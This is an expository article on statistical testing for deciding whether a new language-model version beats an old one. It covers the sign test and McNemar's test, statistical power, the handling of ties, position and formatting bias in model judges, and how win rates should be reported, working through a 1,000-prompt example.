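# Statistical power, ties and early stopping when deciding whether one model version is better than another

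## Paired judgments and the two ways a comparison can go wrong

Developers of AI systems often retrain a language model (a program that writes an answer to a text prompt), change its standing instructions, or compress it to reduce running costs. Each time, someone has to decide whether the new version should replace the old one. The decision usually rests on a comparison in which both versions answer the same prompts, and a person, another model or an answer key determines which version did better on each prompt or whether they tied.

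Chance affects the count because the set holds only some of the prompts users might send, and a model can answer the same prompt differently on another run. A new version that is no better than the old one will therefore still come out ahead in nearly half of all comparisons, and a version that is better can come out level or behind. As a result, the developer may announce an improvement that does not exist or miss a real one. Statistical tests keep the rate of false announcements below a chosen limit and let the developer calculate beforehand how often a real improvement would be missed.

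Dixon and Mood (1946), in *The Statistical Sign Test*, tabulated a test for paired observations that uses only the direction of each difference, not its size. They note in the abstract that it is equivalent to an earlier test by Cole. McNemar (1947), in *Note on the sampling error of the difference between correlated proportions*, gave formulas for comparing two percentages that do not come from independent samples. When comparing model versions, the two tests amount to the same calculation.

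### From answers to wins, losses and ties

Many prompts, such as a request to rewrite an email, have no single correct answer. For these, a judge (a person or another language model) reads both versions' answers to the same prompt and picks the better one or declares neither better. Each verdict is a *paired judgment*, recorded as a win, a loss or a tie for the new version. The *Sign test* entry in StatsRef, an online statistics reference, describes the same scoring, with a plus for the observation judged better, a minus for the poorer one and a zero for no difference. *Multi-Objective Alignment of Language Models for Personalized Psychotherapy* (2026) also uses paired judgments, with the same personas evaluating identical questions across several models, and leaves ties out of the analysis.

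A right-or-wrong benchmark grades each version's answer separately, using an answer key or an automatic check. A question is a win if the new version gets it right and the old one gets it wrong, a loss if the reverse happens, and a tie if both are right or both are wrong.

Either way, evaluators must score both versions by the same standard. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of national evaluation bodies, tells them to always use the same scoring criteria, rubrics and graders, but allows more flexibility in prompt wording and settings. If the aim is to learn what each model can do at its best, a wording that suits only one of them will understate what the other can do. But a developer whose customers will keep their old prompts after the switch has good reason to hold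 the wording fixed.

Suppose a developer runs both versions on 1,000 prompts, and the new version wins on 120, loses on 80 and ties on 800. If the prompts are benchmark questions, the results fit in a two-by-two table. We assume a split of the ties into 500 and 300 for illustration.

| | Old version right | Old version wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **New version right** | 500 (tie) | 120 (win) |
| **New version wrong** | 80 (loss) | 300 (tie) |

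The new version answers 620 questions correctly and the old one 580, so accuracy rises from 58% to 62%.

A paired judgment that is not a tie is a *decided pair*; statisticians call it a discordant pair. There are 200 of them here, so the *decided rate* is 200 out of 1,000, or 20%. The *win share* is the new version's wins divided by the decided pairs: 120 out of 200, or 60%, where 50% would mean no difference. The *net difference* is wins minus losses divided by all prompts, ties included: 40 out of 1,000, or 4 percentage points. On a benchmark it equals the difference in accuracy. One formula connects the three:

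$$\text{net difference} = \text{decided rate} \times (2 \times \text{win share} - 1) = 0.20 \times 0.20 = 0.04$$

A reader who sees "60% win rate" in an announcement will probably think the new version did better on 60% of prompts, when it did better on only 12%.

### The sign test

The *null hypothesis* is the assumption that the two versions are equally good. Equally good versions can still score differently on individual questions. In *When LLMs Get Significantly Worse*, Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026) ran the same model twice on 25,282 benchmark questions. The score changed on 1.3% of them, while overall accuracy moved by 0.02 points. They trace such changes to rounding errors in the computation. Even a model compared with itself therefore produces decided pairs, but under the null hypothesis each decided pair is as likely to be a win as a loss.

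Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, illustrates this with a mixed system that tosses a coin for every prompt to choose between the old version's answer and the new one's. The toss determines the system's score on a prompt unless the two answers tie, in which case the score is the same either way.

The sign test therefore treats the decided pairs as coin tosses. McGill University's *The sign test* gives the textbook form: discard the zeros, and under the null hypothesis the number of positive signs among the rest follows a binomial distribution with probability one half. (Statisticians have proposed other rules for ties, some of which change the question that the test answers.) A fair coin tossed 200 times gives 100 heads on average, with a standard deviation of half the square root of 200, about 7.07. The 120 wins lie 20 above that average, so

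$$z = \frac{120 - 100}{\sqrt{200}/2} = \frac{120 - 80}{\sqrt{200}} = 2.83$$

The second form of the fraction is the handy one: wins minus losses, over the square root of wins plus losses.

The *p-value* is the probability, if the null hypothesis is true, of a result at least as lopsided as the observed one, which here means 120 or more wins, or 80 or fewer. The normal curve gives about 0.005 for z = 2.83, and adding up the exact binomial probabilities gives about 0.006. Two equally good versions with 200 decided pairs would produce a split at least this uneven about six times in a thousand. The calculation assumes that the versions are equally good, so the p-value is not the probability that they are.

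The p-value does not depend on the total of 1,000 prompts. It would be the same if the 120 wins and 80 losses had come from 300 prompts or 30,000, although the net difference would be about 13 points in the first case and 0.13 in the second. *FutureBench* (2026), a benchmark for conflicts between a model's knowledge and the text it is given, provides a real example with few decided pairs. It compares prompt wordings rather than model versions, but the same calculation applies. On 902 items, a change of wording made DeepSeek-V3 adopt a false answer in 22 cases where it had not done so before, and stopped it from doing so in 5. The other 875 items were ties. The change is only 1.9 points, yet the exact p-value is 0.002, lower than in the running example, because 22 against 5 is a very uneven split. With only 12 wins and 8 losses, the win share is the same 60% as in the running example, but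 the p-value is about 0.5.

### False alarms and missed differences

Before looking at the results, the developer fixes a *significance level*, the accepted probability of declaring a difference when there is none. Such a false alarm is called a type I error. The usual level is 5%, though Kübler and colleagues see no deeper justification for this default. If the p-value falls below the level, the developer rejects the null hypothesis and calls the result statistically significant. With 200 decided pairs, the exact test at the 5% level rejects the null hypothesis at 115 or more wins, or at 85 or fewer, so the result of 120 wins is statistically significant.

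The opposite mistake, a type II error, is failing to detect a difference that exists. *Power* is the probability that a test detects a difference of a stated size when it exists. A test's power depends on that size, since larger differences are easier to detect. The following figures apply to the running example's 200 decided pairs, where the test declares a difference at 115 or more wins, or at 85 or fewer.

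| True win share | True net difference, at a decided rate of 20% | Probability of a significant result |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | none | about 4% |
| 55% | 2 points | about 26% |
| 60% | 4 points | about 79% |
| 65% | 6 points | about 99% |

The top row is the false-alarm rate. It is slightly below 5% because wins come in whole numbers and no cut-off gives exactly 5%. The next row shows that a version that is truly 2 points better, which many developers would be glad to ship, would fail this test about three times in four. The test misses it so often because the thousand prompts yield only 200 decided pairs. Raising the power means collecting more decided pairs or accepting more false alarms.

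The test described so far is *two-sided*, which means it counts surprising results in both directions. A *one-sided* test counts them in only one. If the developer asks only whether the new version is better, the p-value is the probability of 120 or more wins, which is about 0.003, half the two-sided value. The number of wins needed at the 5% level drops from 115 to 113, and the power against a true win share of 60% rises from about 79% to 86%. However, the developer can no longer use the test to declare the new version worse. With 80 wins and 120 losses, the same one-sided test would give a p-value of about 0.998.

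Kübler and colleagues choose a one-sided test because they study models that engineers have compressed or sped up, where the only worry is that quality has dropped. That reason is sound, and they had it before collecting any data. But a developer who picks the direction after seeing which version is ahead doubles the false-alarm rate, because they would have tested the other direction if the count had gone the other way.

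### Why McNemar's test is the same calculation

McNemar's problem was that the standard formula for comparing two percentages assumes two independent groups. Patients examined before and after a treatment are one group measured twice, and so are benchmark questions that two model versions answer. The remedy was to look only at the cases where the two measurements disagree. With b and c standing for the two counts of disagreements, McNemar's statistic is

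$$\frac{(b - c)^2}{b + c} = \frac{(120 - 80)^2}{200} = 8$$

One compares this number with a chi-square distribution with one degree of freedom, which is the distribution of a squared standard normal variable. The square root of 8 is 2.83, the same z as in the sign test, so the p-value is again about 0.005. Kübler and colleagues show that the statistic equals the number of decided pairs times the square of (2 × win share − 1), here 200 × 0.04. For a given number of decided pairs, it therefore depends only on the win share.

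The exact form of McNemar's test uses the binomial distribution instead of the chi-square approximation. This makes it the same as the sign test, so the p-value is the same whether a results table is labelled "sign test" or "exact McNemar". Current papers on language models use the test this way. *MameLoshnLM* (2026), which compares a Yiddish model with Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, counts the words that only one of the two models gets right and passes the counts to an ordinary binomial function. *Generating Workflow DAGs from Natural Language with Non-Reasoning LLMs* (2026) says it uses the test to check whether the disagreements are consistent with a fair coin.

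Reducing a comparison to a win or a loss discards information that can matter. Both tests ignore the size of a difference, so a slightly clumsier sentence and dangerous medical advice each count as one loss. Kübler and colleagues found that when answers had finer scores than right and wrong, reducing those scores to wins and losses made their tests less effective.

### Why both versions should answer the same prompts

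Wang uses exams to explain why pairing helps. If one student scores 50% on this year's exam and another scored 60% on last year's, last year's exam may have been easier. If both took the same exam, the 10-point gap can't be due to a difference in difficulty, so it is stronger evidence that the second student is better.

Pairing changes the conclusion in the running example. Suppose an analyst receives only the two accuracies, 62% and 58%, and treats them as if they came from separate sets of 1,000 questions. The standard error of the difference, which measures how much it typically varies by chance, is then about 2.2 points. The 4-point gap is 1.8 standard errors, with a p-value of about 0.07, so the analyst reports no significant improvement. The paired analysis of the same answers has a standard error of 1.4 points and a p-value of 0.005.

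The reason lies in a formula that Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, applies to language models. The variance of a difference is

$$\text{Var}(A - B) = \text{Var}(A) + \text{Var}(B) - 2\,\text{Cov}(A, B)$$

where A and B are the two versions' scores on a question. The covariance is positive when the versions tend to succeed on the same questions and fail on the same questions. A set with more than its share of hard questions pulls both scores down together, and the subtraction removes the common part. An analysis that ignores the pairing leaves out the last term. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026), an audit of a document-classification benchmark, calls an unpaired test on such data both invalid and less powerful: invalid because its formula assumes an independence that the shared documents rule out.

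How much pairing helps depends on that covariance, and the benefit can be close to zero. If 780 of the 800 ties in the table were questions both versions got right and only 20 were questions both got wrong, accuracy would be 90% against 86%. The unpaired standard error would fall to 1.45 points, hardly more than the paired one, because two versions this accurate would both be right on most questions even if their mistakes were unrelated. Pairing would still be the correct analysis, and it requires nothing extra.

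But versions of one model usually have much in common. Kübler and colleagues take an accuracy of 50% and a decided rate of 10% as typical for compressed models, and calculate that ignoring the pairing would overstate the uncertainty by a factor of about 2.2. For pairs of models more generally, Wang finds that a model with 50% accuracy on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, must lead by about 11 percentage points to reach p = 0.05 in an unpaired analysis, and by about 8 in a typical paired one. Preference judgments are already paired, because the judge compares two answers to the same prompt and a hard prompt is hard for both models.

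### Which prompts the conclusion covers

The developer needs a test because they want to know how the versions compare on prompts outside this set of 1,000. If they cared only about these prompts, and neither version's answers ever varied between runs, they could conclude without a test that the new version is 4 points better.

In Wang's example, one model answers 50 of 100 true-or-false questions correctly and another answers 52, and each model gives the same answers every time. The second model is certainly ahead on those questions. On another 100 questions of the same kind, the order could easily flip, because the random choice of questions alone moves a score by about 5. Wang allows that sometimes only the specific questions matter, as with a driving test whose questions are public, but this is not true of most evaluations.

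Miller makes the wider aim explicit by assuming that the questions are a random sample from a hypothetical, infinite "super-population". In *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, a report for the US standards agency NIST, Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) call performance on the included questions *benchmark accuracy* and performance on the broader universe of similar questions *generalized accuracy*. NIST notes in its announcement of the report that some pairs of models differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

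The p-value in the running example concerns the broader universe of questions, and it relies on the assumption that the 1,000 prompts are a random sample from that universe. If they were drawn at random from last month's customer traffic, the result applies to traffic like last month's. Benchmark questions are usually selected by hand, so the result applies to the questions the same person would have gone on selecting, which may have little to do with what customers ask. Even a very small p-value doesn't correct for that mismatch. For preference judgments, "better" also means better according to the particular person or model that judged the responses.

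### "Better", "not meaningfully worse" and "no difference detected"

The running example supports the claim that the new version is better on prompts of this kind, but the size of the improvement is less certain. Its 95% confidence interval, a range computed by a method that captures the true value in 95% of repeated comparisons, runs from about 1.2 to 6.8 points.

A comparison that detects no difference can still be compatible with a large one. *Calculation and rejection diverge in language models tested at known mechanical limits* (2026) reports how often models reject flawed problems under different prompt wordings. Claude Fable 5.1 rejected 15 of 20 problems under one wording and 18 of 20 under another. Five pairs were decided, meaning that the model rejected the problem under only one of the two wordings, and four of the five favoured the second wording. The p-value is 0.38, and the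 95% interval for the difference runs from −7 to +37 points. Five decided pairs are too few to reach the 5% level in a two-sided exact test, since even a five-to-zero split gives p = 0.06. In the same paper, Claude Opus 5.5 rejected all 18 flawed problems in another set under both wordings, which left no decided pairs, and the interval still extends 18 points either way.

Larger test sets make it possible to detect smaller differences. The audit of RVL-CDIP could detect paired differences of about 0.35 points on a test set of 38,377 documents, but only differences of 1.2 to 2.4 points or more on one of 1,001. A finding of "no difference detected" therefore means little unless the reader knows how small a difference the comparison could have detected.

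A developer who wants to replace a model with a cheaper one often needs to establish a third claim, that the new version is *not meaningfully worse*. Failing to find a difference does not establish this. Suppose the 1,000 prompts had given 95 wins and 105 losses. The p-value is about 0.5, so the test detects no difference, but the interval runs from 3.8 points worse to 1.8 points better. If a loss of 3 points would be unacceptable, this comparison has not ruled it out. A *non-inferiority test* addresses the claim directly by checking whether any loss is smaller than a margin the developer fixed in advance.

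A version can also be detectably worse and still pass such a test. Kübler and colleagues compared Llama 3.3 70B with a variant that stores its intermediate results at lower precision, using 20,282 questions. Accuracy fell by 0.29 points, with a p-value of 0.025 when they pooled all the questions. The standard error was 0.14 points, so the loss is very unlikely to exceed 1 point. A developer who had set the margin at 1 point could therefore adopt the variant while reporting that it is worse.

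## What a tie means and how to analyse it

The sign test in the running example used 200 of the 1,000 paired judgments and ignored the 800 ties. Statisticians have disagreed about that step since the 1940s, and here it determines whether the result is significant at the 5% level. The p-value is about 0.005 if the analyst drops the ties, but about 0.21 if the analyst gives each version half of them and runs the textbook binomial test. A developer therefore needs to choose a rule for ties before the comparison begins, and the choice depends partly on what produces them.

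### Where ties come from

On a right-or-wrong benchmark, the sign test treats all ties the same, whether both versions get the question right (500 questions in the running example) or both get it wrong (300). But the two kinds of tie need different remedies. If both versions get most of the tied questions right, the benchmark is too easy to separate them, and harder questions would yield more decided pairs. If both get most of them wrong, the benchmark may be too hard, or its answer key may contain mistakes.

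A tie in a preference judgment seems to be weak evidence that the two models are equally good. Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Drawing Conclusions from Draws*, studied votes from Chatbot Arena, a public website where users put a question to two unnamed models and pick the better answer or declare a draw. In each of three sets of votes, roughly 30% to 40% were draws. If draws reflected equal ability, they would be more common between models with similar ratings. But across 106,000 votes, the gap in ratings made almost no difference to how often users declared a draw, and draws became slightly rarer only in the most unequal tenth of the pairings.

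Draws depended more on the question than on the ratings. GPT-4.1 scored 3,000 of the questions from 0 to 5 for difficulty and subjectivity. Draws were 37% more likely on questions with a difficulty score of 0, and 35% more likely on those with a subjectivity score of 0. Most other scores made no clear difference, so easy and factual questions account for only some of the draws. Still, a developer who sees 800 ties has probably learned more about the prompts than about the two versions.

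Some ties come from the judge. Zhao, Wang and Chen (2026), in *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention*, built pairs of answers for which they had good grounds to say what the verdict should be:

- In the *equivalent* pairs, the two answers had the same content, but one of them displayed its sources. The right verdict is a tie.
- In the *soft* pairs, one answer was slightly more specific. Human annotators mostly called these ties too.
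- In the *moderate* pairs, both answers reached the correct result, but one left out a step of the supporting evidence. Two annotators both preferred the complete answer in 91 of 100 pairs.

The researchers then gave model judges increasingly strict instructions to ignore citations and presentation. When told to put correctness first, Claude Sonnet 4.6 declared a tie on 42% of the moderate pairs and DeepSeek V4-Flash on 33%, compared with 9% for humans. Humans had also called a tie on only about 12% of the pairs that Sonnet tied and 15% of those that DeepSeek tied. Under the strictest instruction, intended as a stress test, GPT-5.5 picked the better answer only 2% of the time. But when one answer was plainly wrong, the judges still chose correctly at least 93% of the time. A developer who checks a judge only on obvious cases would therefore not notice that it no longer detects smaller differences.

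A coarse scale has a similar effect. Many evaluations ask a judge to score each answer separately, which produces a tie whenever two answers get the same score. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) compares this method with direct comparison on the same 7,000 pairs. Separate scoring produced ties on 59.8% of the pairs, and direct comparison on 3.9%. In 3,662 pairs, the scores tied although the study's reference standard preferred one answer. When the judge compared those pairs directly, it nearly always chose one answer, and 78.5% of its verdicts were correct, so it could detect a difference in most of them.

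### Verdicts that change with the order of the answers

Model judges sometimes favour an answer because of its position in the prompt. The usual precaution is to judge each pair of answers twice, reversing their order the second time. *Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) describes the common rule of keeping the verdict if it is the same in both orders and recording a tie otherwise.

This can produce many ties. In *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores* (2026), a study of models that judge how relevant a text is to a search query, reversed verdicts produced tie rates from about 24% to over 45%, depending on the model. On the remaining pairs, every model was right more than 85% of the time. Asking the judge how sure it is does not help identify the unstable verdicts. In about 75% of the ties, the model gave contradictory verdicts in the two orders with confidence above 0.95 each time.

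When swapping the order reverses the verdict, the resulting tie is some evidence that the difference in quality is small. *Pair Difficulty Matters* (2026) cites earlier work showing that order affects pairs of similar quality far more than pairs of very different quality.

Soumik found almost no position bias in five judges. On pairs of identical answers, their preference for one position over the other was at most 0.04 on a scale from −1 to 1. A second call with the answers in reverse order is still needed. Kassis (2026), in *MIMEO*, tested files that give an AI agent the published views of a named expert, and had four newer models judge the agent's answers in both orders. The two verdicts agreed on between 32% and 93% of pairs, depending on the judge, the task and the question asked. A judge can have no bias on average and still change its verdict often if it favours the first answer on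 some close pairs and the second on others.

Researchers handle these disagreements in several ways. Kassis scores a win as 1, a tie as 0.5 and a loss as 0, then averages the two verdicts, so one win and one tie give 0.75 and count in the new version's favour. *Before the Action* (2026), a benchmark for generating hypotheses, also averages the verdicts. *Prompt Perturbation for Reliable LLM Evaluation over Comparison Graphs* (2026) has one of its judges score the two answers separately, from 1 to 5, when the verdicts from the two orders disagree, and records a tie only if the scores are equal. *Aspect-wise Pairwise Tournaments for Test-Time Selection* (2026) picks the winner at random.

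A random pick is reasonable in a tournament, where somebody has to advance to the next round. In a test it dilutes the evidence. Suppose 200 of the 800 ties in the running example were reversed verdicts. If the developer records them as ties, z stays at 2.83. If the developer settles them by coin toss, about 100 go to each side, and the count becomes roughly 220 wins against 180 losses. The margin is still 40, but now it stands against the noise of 400 decided pairs:

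$$z = \frac{220 - 180}{\sqrt{400}} = 2.0$$

The p-value rises from 0.005 to about 0.05, and another set of coin tosses would give a different value. Recording a tie or averaging the two verdicts avoids this.

### When to allow ties, force a choice or use a finer scale

*Aspect-wise Pairwise Tournaments for Test-Time Selection* gives its judge a "no preference" option because both answers may be equally correct or equally wrong, and forcing a choice would then add noise. In the results on separate scoring, however, many ties concealed a real difference, which is a reason to force a choice. Whether forcing one is better depends on how often the forced verdict would be right.

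Suppose the developer in the running example asks the judge to choose a winner on all 800 tied prompts. With 1,000 decided pairs, the new version must lead by about 90 instead of 40 to keep z at 2.83. The forced verdicts must therefore add a lead of 50, which requires a split of at least 425 to 375 in its favour. If they split 400 to 400, z drops to 1.26 and the result is no longer significant. If they split 60% to 40%, like the pairs already decided, z rises to 6.3. Forcing a choice is therefore worthwhile even if the judge has only a modest tendency to pick the better answer, provided the new version is better on those prompts.

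A judge with nothing else to go on may choose by appearance. Soumik presented judges with pairs of answers that had identical content, one in formatted markdown and one in plain prose. Four of the five judges strongly preferred the markdown, with scores between +0.40 and +0.76 on a scale from −1 to 1, even though they could have called a tie. Two human annotators who looked at 30 of the pairs preferred the markdown only 57% of the time. If a new version uses more headings and bullet points, forced verdicts may turn hundreds of real ties into a false lead for that version, and more data would make the lead more statistically significant.

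Allowing ties is therefore the safer default, but the developer should check how the judge uses them. The developer can test the judge on pairs like those Zhao and colleagues built, including some that people agree are equivalent and some that people agree differ moderately. If the judge picks winners among the equivalent pairs, it is responding to something irrelevant. If it calls ties among the moderately different pairs, it needs a less restrictive prompt or a procedure that strips out presentation before judging. Zhao and colleagues' two-step version of this procedure restored correct verdicts on 96.5% to 100% of the moderate pairs, at more than five times the cost of a single call.

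A finer scale is useful when the size of a difference matters. *Before the Action* uses five verdicts, from "significantly better" for one side through a tie to "significantly better" for the other, and scores them 1, 0.75, 0.5, 0.25 and 0. The sign test would reduce these to wins, losses and ties. To use the extra detail, the developer needs a test such as the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which ranks the differences by magnitude. Kassis reports it alongside the sign test for that reason.

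### Four rules applied to the running example

Once the verdicts are in, the analyst has to do something with the 800 ties. These are the main options.

| Rule | Count tested against 50% | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Drop ties | 120 of 200 | p about 0.005 |
| Count half for each version and use the binomial | 520 of 1,000 | p about 0.21 |
| Assign each tie by coin toss | about 492 to 548 of 1,000 in most runs | varies between runs |
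| Count ties as non-wins | 120 of 1,000 | never significant |

Counting each tie as half a win gives the new version 120 + 400 = 520 points. The number of heads in 1,000 fair coin tosses has a standard deviation of 15.8, so 520 is only 1.26 standard deviations above the expected 500.

If coin tosses decide the ties, the expected total is also 520, but the tosses add a standard deviation of 14.1. About one run in five would give a significant result, and about one in fourteen would put the new version behind. Two analysts with the same data could then report opposite conclusions without either making an arithmetical mistake.

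If ties count as non-wins, the new version cannot reach a 50% win rate. Only 200 of the 1,000 pairs were decided, so even winning all of them would have given it a win rate of 20%.

Half credit looks like the fairest of these rules, and as a way of scoring it is fine. The 520 points out of 1,000 are another way to write the net difference, since 0.52 is one half plus half of 0.04. The fault lies in the variance that the binomial test assumes. Score each prompt 1 for a win, ½ for a tie and 0 for a loss. If the versions are equally good, the mean score is ½. A decided pair lies ½ away from that mean and contributes ¼ to the variance, while a tie lies exactly on the mean and contributes nothing. The variance per prompt is therefore

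$$\text{decided rate} \times \tfrac{1}{4} = 0.20 \times 0.25 = 0.05$$

and the standard deviation of the total is the square root of 1,000 × 0.05, or 7.07. With this figure,

$$z = \frac{520 - 500}{7.07} = 2.83$$

which is the result of the sign test again. The binomial formula uses ¼ for every prompt, as if each tie had been a coin toss that could have gone either way. This shrinks z by the square root of the decided rate. At a decided rate of 20%, z falls to less than half its proper value. At 5%, which is realistic for a lightly compressed model, it falls to less than a quarter. The mistake therefore does most damage when the two versions are most alike.

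### Why dropping ties is better than splitting or randomising them

Dixon and Mood proposed the half-and-half rule in their 1946 paper on the sign test. Five years later, Dixon and Massey advised readers to omit ties instead. Hemelrijk's *A Theorem on the Sign Test When Ties Are Present* (1952) cites both recommendations and proves that, at the same significance level, the test that omits ties is at least as powerful as the binomial test that splits them, whatever the true probabilities of a win, a loss and a tie.

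Hemelrijk's proof holds the number of ties fixed and compares the results that lead each test to reject the null hypothesis. Both tests reject when the wins are far enough above or below half of the decided pairs. Any split lopsided enough for the half-and-half test to reject is also lopsided enough for the test that omits ties, so the test that omits ties rejects at least as often. In numerical examples, it usually rejects more often, and the advantage grows with the share of ties.

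In the running example, with 800 ties, the test that drops them rejects at 115 or more wins out of 200. The half-and-half test needs a total of 532 out of 1,000, which takes 132 wins because the ties contribute 400. If the true win share is 60%, the first test detects the difference about 79% of the time and the second about 5%. With 200 decided pairs, two equally good versions would produce a false alarm in fewer than 1 in 100,000 runs of the half-and-half test, even though the developer accepted a 5% risk.

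Breaking ties by coin toss keeps the false-alarm rate correct, because under the null hypothesis a tie is as likely to become a win as a loss. But Putter showed in *The Treatment of Ties in Some Nonparametric Tests* (1955) that it reduces the power of the one-sided sign test, both exactly and in large samples. The tosses contain no information about the versions, so they only add noise to the information from the decided pairs.

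### The search for a better test

These two results leave open whether some other use of the ties would beat dropping them. Putter also proposed a large-sample test, whose statistic is the same z as in the running example. Krauth (1973), in *An Asymptotic UMP Sign Test in the Presence of Ties*, argued that Putter's one-sided test is asymptotically uniformly most powerful, meaning that in large samples no other valid test would detect any real improvement more often. Krauth stressed that the test takes ties into account, whereas the usual practice omits them. The formula contains only wins and losses, but the theory behind the test differs from the usual practice by treating the number of ties as random.

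Irle and Klosener (1980) corrected Krauth in *Note on the Sign Test in the Presence of Ties*, showing that no uniformly most powerful sign test exists for certain hypotheses of this kind. So there is no general proof that dropping ties is the best rule, and statisticians kept looking for alternatives.

Coakley and Heise took an idea from that correction and proposed counting each tie as two thirds of a win, with a critical value that depends on the tie rate. *A Trinomial Test for Paired Data When There are Many Ties* (Bian, McAleer and Wong, 2010) reports that Coakley, Heise and Wittkowski later found this test to be biased, meaning that it is less likely to reject the null hypothesis for some real improvements than when there is no difference. They concluded that the weight should be one half, which makes the test the same as Putter's.

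Bian and colleagues argue that the sign test wastes the information in ties, and they propose their own replacement, the *trinomial test*. Its statistic is wins minus losses. They calculate how this number would vary if wins, losses and ties had fixed probabilities, with wins and losses equally likely, and they estimate the probability of a tie from the share of ties in the data. They compare the two tests on 100,000 simulated samples of ten pairs, one-sided and at a nominal 5% level. The figures below come from their power table. In the last two columns, the new version has a 10% chance of losing each pair and wins every other pair that is not a tie.

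| True share of ties | No difference: sign test rejects | No difference: trinomial test rejects | Real difference: sign test detects | Real difference: trinomial test detects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.9% | 2.2% | 70.8% | 73.0% |
| 20% | 2.1% | 3.3% | 60.8% | 69.1% |
| 30% | 2.0% | 3.6% | 46.8% | 59.5% |
| 50% | 1.3% | 3.3% | 18.5% | 31.2% |

The trinomial test's apparent advantage over the sign test, which is largest when there are many ties, comes at least partly from its higher false-alarm rate. The sign test's true false-alarm rate here is between 1.3% and 2.1%, far below the 5% limit, because with so few decided pairs the possible p-values are far apart and the next possible cutoff would exceed 5%. The trinomial test's rate is closer to 5%, and a test that rejects more often when there is no difference will also reject more often when there is one.

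In the rejection regions that Bian and colleagues list for ten pairs, the trinomial test rejects the null hypothesis in only two cases where the sign test does not: four wins, no losses and six ties; and six wins, one loss and three ties. The sign test's one-sided p-value is 0.0625 in both. The trinomial test therefore gains power by also rejecting the null hypothesis for results that just miss the 5% level under the sign test. This gain is legitimate because the trinomial test's false-alarm rate stays below 5% in every row of the table. It matters with ten pairs but hardly at all with 200 decided pairs.

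Bian and colleagues also claim that the trinomial test has substantially higher power in large samples, but their argument fails. Their theorem applies only when the critical value of z is larger than √(number of decided pairs) × (2 × win share − 1). By their own power formula, this is when the sign test detects the difference less than half the time, and developers would not plan a comparison with such low power. In the running example, the critical value is 1.64 and the other quantity is 2.83, so the theorem does not apply. Their formulas give the sign test 88.6% power and the trinomial test 88.3%.

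Even that small gap comes from approximations. In large samples, the trinomial test divides wins minus losses by the square root of the number of decided pairs, which equals the number of prompts times the estimated probability of a decided pair. The statistic is 40 divided by the square root of 200, or 2.83, and the two tests are the same.

### Whether ties are evidence of no difference

A more fundamental objection to the sign test is that it ignores the number of ties. *On Zeroes in Sign and Signed Rank Tests* (Dey, Manjourides and Randles, 2019) begins with 20 patients whose heart rates were measured before and after a drug. The rate rose in 15 patients, fell in 3 and stayed the same in 2. The sign test drops the 2 ties and gives a p-value of 0.0075. With the same 15 rises and 3 falls, the p-value would still be 0.0075 if there had been 12 ties. Dey and colleagues report that statisticians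 with practical experience often object to this, because a patient whose heart rate does not change is evidence that the drug has no effect.

Their alternative is a test about the typical patient. Textbooks often describe the sign test as a test of the median, the middle value when all the changes are put in order. The median is a rise only if more than half of all patients show a rise. When unchanged patients are included, the null hypothesis becomes that neither rises nor falls make up more than half of the population, so every unchanged patient counts in its favour. With 15 rises and 3 falls, the p-value of this test is 0.0075 with no unchanged patients, 0.022 with 2, 0.067 with 4 and 0.57 with 12. In the last case exactly half of the 30 patients show a rise, which is no evidence that a typical patient would.

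The two tests give different results because they measure different things. Dey and colleagues make this point and ask researchers to decide whether they want to know what a typical response is or which kind of change is more common. Zeros belong in the test when the aim is to find the typical response, but they are irrelevant to which change is more common, and the analyst should then discard them. Dey and colleagues think most applications call for finding the typical response.

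Comparisons of model versions mostly call for a test of whether wins outnumber losses, rather than a test of the typical (median) result. In the running example only 20% of pairs are decided, so the typical result is plainly a tie, and a test of the median could not detect an improvement even if one version won every decided pair. Suppose a new version fixes ten crashes on 1,000 prompts and causes none. The sign test gives p = 0.002, while the test of the median finds no evidence of any effect, even though a developer would want to ship the fix.

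Dey and colleagues also describe zeros that have a different meaning. In a study of an AIDS drug, some patients had no detectable antigen in their blood before treatment, so their level could not fall any further. Benchmarks have a similar limit. In the running example, the old version answered 580 questions correctly, and on those the new version could only tie or lose. The 500 ties among them are therefore hardly evidence that the new version is no better.

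Still, the objection identifies something the p-value leaves out. The p-value would be the same if the 120 wins and 80 losses came from 30,000 prompts, even though more than 99% of prompts would then tie and the improvement might not be worth the trouble of switching. The remedy is to report the number of prompts and the share that tie next to the p-value, without changing the test.

The working rule is to **test on the decided pairs, and report the net difference and the tie rate over all prompts**. For the running example, a complete statement would be that the new version won on 12% of prompts, lost on 8% and tied on 80%, a net difference of 4 points (95% interval 1.2 to 6.8; exact sign test, p = 0.006). Including the tie rate lets readers see that the two versions tie on the typical prompt.

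The rule has one exception. Bian and colleagues report that Wittkowski advised analysts to ask whether ties come from the phenomenon itself or from rounding, and to consider including them if they come from rounding. A coarse scoring scale produces ties by rounding. In that case, measuring again with direct comparisons or finer scores is better than looking for a formula to recover the lost detail. Ties also reduce the number of decided pairs, so a comparison with a high tie rate needs more prompts.

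### How current evaluations report ties

Kassis follows much the same rule in *MIMEO*, which runs an exact sign test on decided pairs only and also reports the average score over all pairs, with half credit for ties. Other evaluations depart from this rule, sometimes for good reasons. When Soumik measures how often a model judge agrees with people, a tie from the judge counts as correct only if the human label is also a tie. A tie is one of the judge's possible answers in that study, so dropping ties would hide some of its mistakes.

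Public leaderboards usually report a single rate, which can change greatly depending on how ties are counted. GDPval is a set of 1,320 work tasks from 44 occupations, on which professionals compare a model's output with a human expert's without knowing which is which. According to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, its public leaderboard gives both a win rate and a rate of wins plus ties. The running example shows how far apart the two rates can be.

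| Headline figure | New version |
|---|---|
| Wins, as a share of all prompts | 12% |
| Wins plus half of ties | 52% |
| Wins, as a share of decided pairs | 60% |
| Wins plus ties | 92% |

All four figures correctly describe the same 1,000 verdicts. The 92% can give a false impression of near-total dominance, because the old version would score 88% by the same measure. A rate of wins plus ties can support the claim that one model is rarely worse than another, but it is little help in deciding which is better. Reporting the tie rate alongside any of these figures makes its meaning clear.

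### Ranking several models when there are ties

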